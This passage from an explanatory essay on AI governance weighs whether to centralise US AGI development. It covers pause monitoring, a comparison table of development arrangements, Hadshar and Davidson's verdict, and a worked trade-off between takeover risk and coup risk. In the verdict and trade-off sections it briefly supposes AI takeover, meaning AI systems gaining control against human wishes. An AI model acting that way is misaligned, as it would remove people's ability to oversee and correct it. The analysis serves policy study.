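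A pause gets harder to maintain over time. The United States and China keep making chips, so a country that starts cheating later can work faster. In Gan's example, China is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying American advances. It would need 12 months to catch up in secret if it started on the first day of the pause, but less than six if it started two years later. The United States would have to pay for increasingly close monitoring, which after 18.9 months would cost more than the agreement was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and joint safety research would also help. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but any long pause would need cheaper inspections or a limit on new chips.

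### The alternatives side by side

This table compares each alternative with a single American laboratory trying to stay ahead of China. A question mark means the entry could easily be wrong.

| Alternative | Racing | Theft and misuse | Coup risk | Citizens' influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several regulated companies | Worse at home, because companies still compete within the rules; perhaps better abroad, because China has less to fear (?) | Slightly worse: more sites to guard, though the state can help (?) | Lower: rivals can expose a plotter, and a president needs several companies to comply | Greater: companies compete to sell good models |
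| Public developer alongside private ones | Worse at home: one more competitor, though a cautious one may calm the others (?) | Slightly worse: another set of weights to guard (?) | Lower, but less so if officials can turn to their own developer when companies refuse (?) | Greater: people have a say as both customers and voters |
| Allied partnership | Same at home once it absorbs the companies; perhaps better abroad, because allies make a surprise attack harder (?) | Similar: American guards, but more countries with access | Slightly lower: allies would notice a plot but have no veto (?) | Slightly greater: the public in several countries debates it (?) |
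| International project | Same at home; abroad, a larger lead but a more alarming rival (?) | Similar: a divided key makes theft harder, but more staff and sites make it easier (?) | Lower if the shutdown switches and divided key work (?) | Slightly greater, mostly for people outside the United States (?) |
| Agreed halt | Much better while it lasts | Better for future models; no change for those already public | Lower: nobody gets the most powerful models, though states gain powers of inspection (?) | Greater: the economy needs people's work for longer |

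The halt does best on all four measures, but it is the least likely to happen because it needs two rival governments to agree and keep their word. Among the arrangements the United States could adopt alone, those with several developers are better at preventing coups and preserving citizens' influence, while the single laboratory is better at limiting domestic racing and perhaps at preventing theft.

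### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it "very unclear" whether centralising AI development would be good or bad. Their best guess was that it would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. They also expected the benefits to be small, because China would respond by working faster and trying harder to steal model weights, and because the American government could restrain and protect several companies without merging them.

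They listed what would change their minds:

- Only a central project can protect its weights well enough.
- Regulation fails to stop companies from racing dangerously.
- China cannot speed up much, perhaps for lack of chips, so a merger lengthens the American lead.
- Someone designs a central project that reliably shares its models and prevents coups.
- AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against human wishes, or the spread of catastrophic weapons turns out to be a much greater danger than concentrated power.
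- A very good central project becomes achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects are all bad.
- Centralisation is going to happen anyway.

American rules for frontier companies are still mostly voluntary, which makes regulation more likely to fail and so strengthens the case for a central project. But the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling lets the President dismiss most of the people who might restrain such a project, which makes a safe one harder to design. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* supplies some of the missing design, but not the safeguards against concentrated power.

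Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, below 10%. Many people think it is higher. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong, and a 20% estimate from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, though neither figure covers only takeover. A higher risk makes safety more important, but it favours a single laboratory only if that laboratory would be more careful than the companies. Scher and colleagues, who are among the most worried about takeover, want a halt.

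Supporters of state control such as Ackerman can also reply that power is already concentrated, and Belfield notes that rising costs alone would leave very few developers. This is a good argument for controlling the companies but a weaker one for merging them, because four powerful executives can expose one another and the state can still act against any of them.

A fairer objection is that people often compare a badly run laboratory with well-regulated companies. The same government would be in charge either way, and a government that could not regulate four companies would probably run a laboratory badly too. Hadshar and Davidson accept this, and think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of developers. But weak regulation is easier to repair than a badly run laboratory, because a later Congress can strengthen the rules, while a laboratory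 leader who has escaped control may block any attempt at reform.

### Whether centralisation is inevitable

If a merger is going to happen anyway, planning a good one early is better than improvising. Hadshar and Davidson agree, but they reject the three usual arguments that a merger will happen.

The first argument is that training will become so expensive that only one developer can afford it. Rising costs do lead to fewer developers, but not necessarily to one. If developing AGI costs $100 billion and brings in $250 billion, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit, though the revenue would have to be well over twice the cost because competition would lower prices. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies.

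Another argument for a single state-run laboratory is that one company's AI will start improving itself and leave everyone else behind. The government could prevent this by having outsiders oversee the leader and making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one. These rules would have to be in force before the company pulled ahead.

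The last argument is that the government will take over for reasons of national security. Barnett and Scher do not expect light regulation to last once AI becomes important to the armed forces, and Forethought expects that a government would step in if a private company were about to build AGI. Both predictions are plausible, but a government can step in without taking over, through contracts, licences or partnerships. Belfield thinks outright nationalisation very unlikely because of its cost, the legal obstacles and the government's lack of recent experience. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that a government with only one capable AI supplier "would have no leverage", which gives officials a selfish reason to keep several.

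A merger is therefore possible but not inevitable, which is a good reason to prepare a design for one but not to bring one about.

### Which estimates decide the question

The main trade-off is between the risk of AI takeover and the risk that people seize power illegitimately. Let *T* be how much centralising would reduce the risk of takeover, *P* how much it would increase the risk of a seizure of power, and *b* how bad a seizure is compared with a takeover. Centralising is worthwhile if *T* is greater than *b* × *P*.

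Suppose a seizure of power is half as bad as a takeover, and a merger raises the risk of a seizure from 5% to 12%. That increase is as bad as a 3.5-point rise in takeover risk (0.5 × 7). A fall in takeover risk from 20% to 15% would outweigh it, but a fall from 8% to 6% would not. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Takeover risk | Risk of a seizure of power | Relative badness | Gain | Cost | Worthwhile? |
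|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 15% | 5% to 12% | 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 8% to 6% | 5% to 12% | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | No |
| 8% to 6% | 5% to 7%, with strong limits | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 20% to 15% | 5% to 12% | 1 | 5 | 7 | No |
| 20% to 21%, if the laboratory races China | 5% to 12% | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 | No |

The starting risk matters because a merger can achieve less when the risk is small. In the first two rows, a merger has to remove 3.5 percentage points of takeover risk to break even, which is about a sixth of a 20% risk but almost half of an 8% risk. Someone who shares Hadshar and Davidson's estimate of less than 10% would need to believe that a merger removes more than a third of the risk.

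The gain also depends on the alternative. A fall from 20% to 15% might be reasonable if the alternative is leaving companies with hardly any rules. If regulation alone would bring the risk down to 16%, the merger lowers it by only one more point and is no longer worthwhile. In Gan's race model, one binding rule for all companies slows them as much as a merger would, so the extra gain could be close to zero.

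Suppose a merger also cuts the risk of catastrophic misuse from 6% to 4%, and such misuse is half as bad as a takeover. That reduction is equivalent to one point of takeover risk, which raises the total gain in the second row to three points, still less than the loss of 3.5.

The last term is which country builds such AI first. Suppose the merger lowers China's chance of doing so from 20% to 15%, and someone considers that outcome a fifth as bad as a takeover. This adds one point to the merger's benefits, which then outweigh its harms by four points to 3.5. But if China speeds up in response and its chance rises to 25%, the merger loses a point instead, and its total benefit is only two points, less than the harm.

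Many people would prefer an American victory because the United States is a democracy. That advantage disappears if whoever controls the laboratory seizes power, so the value of winning also depends on the risk of a coup.
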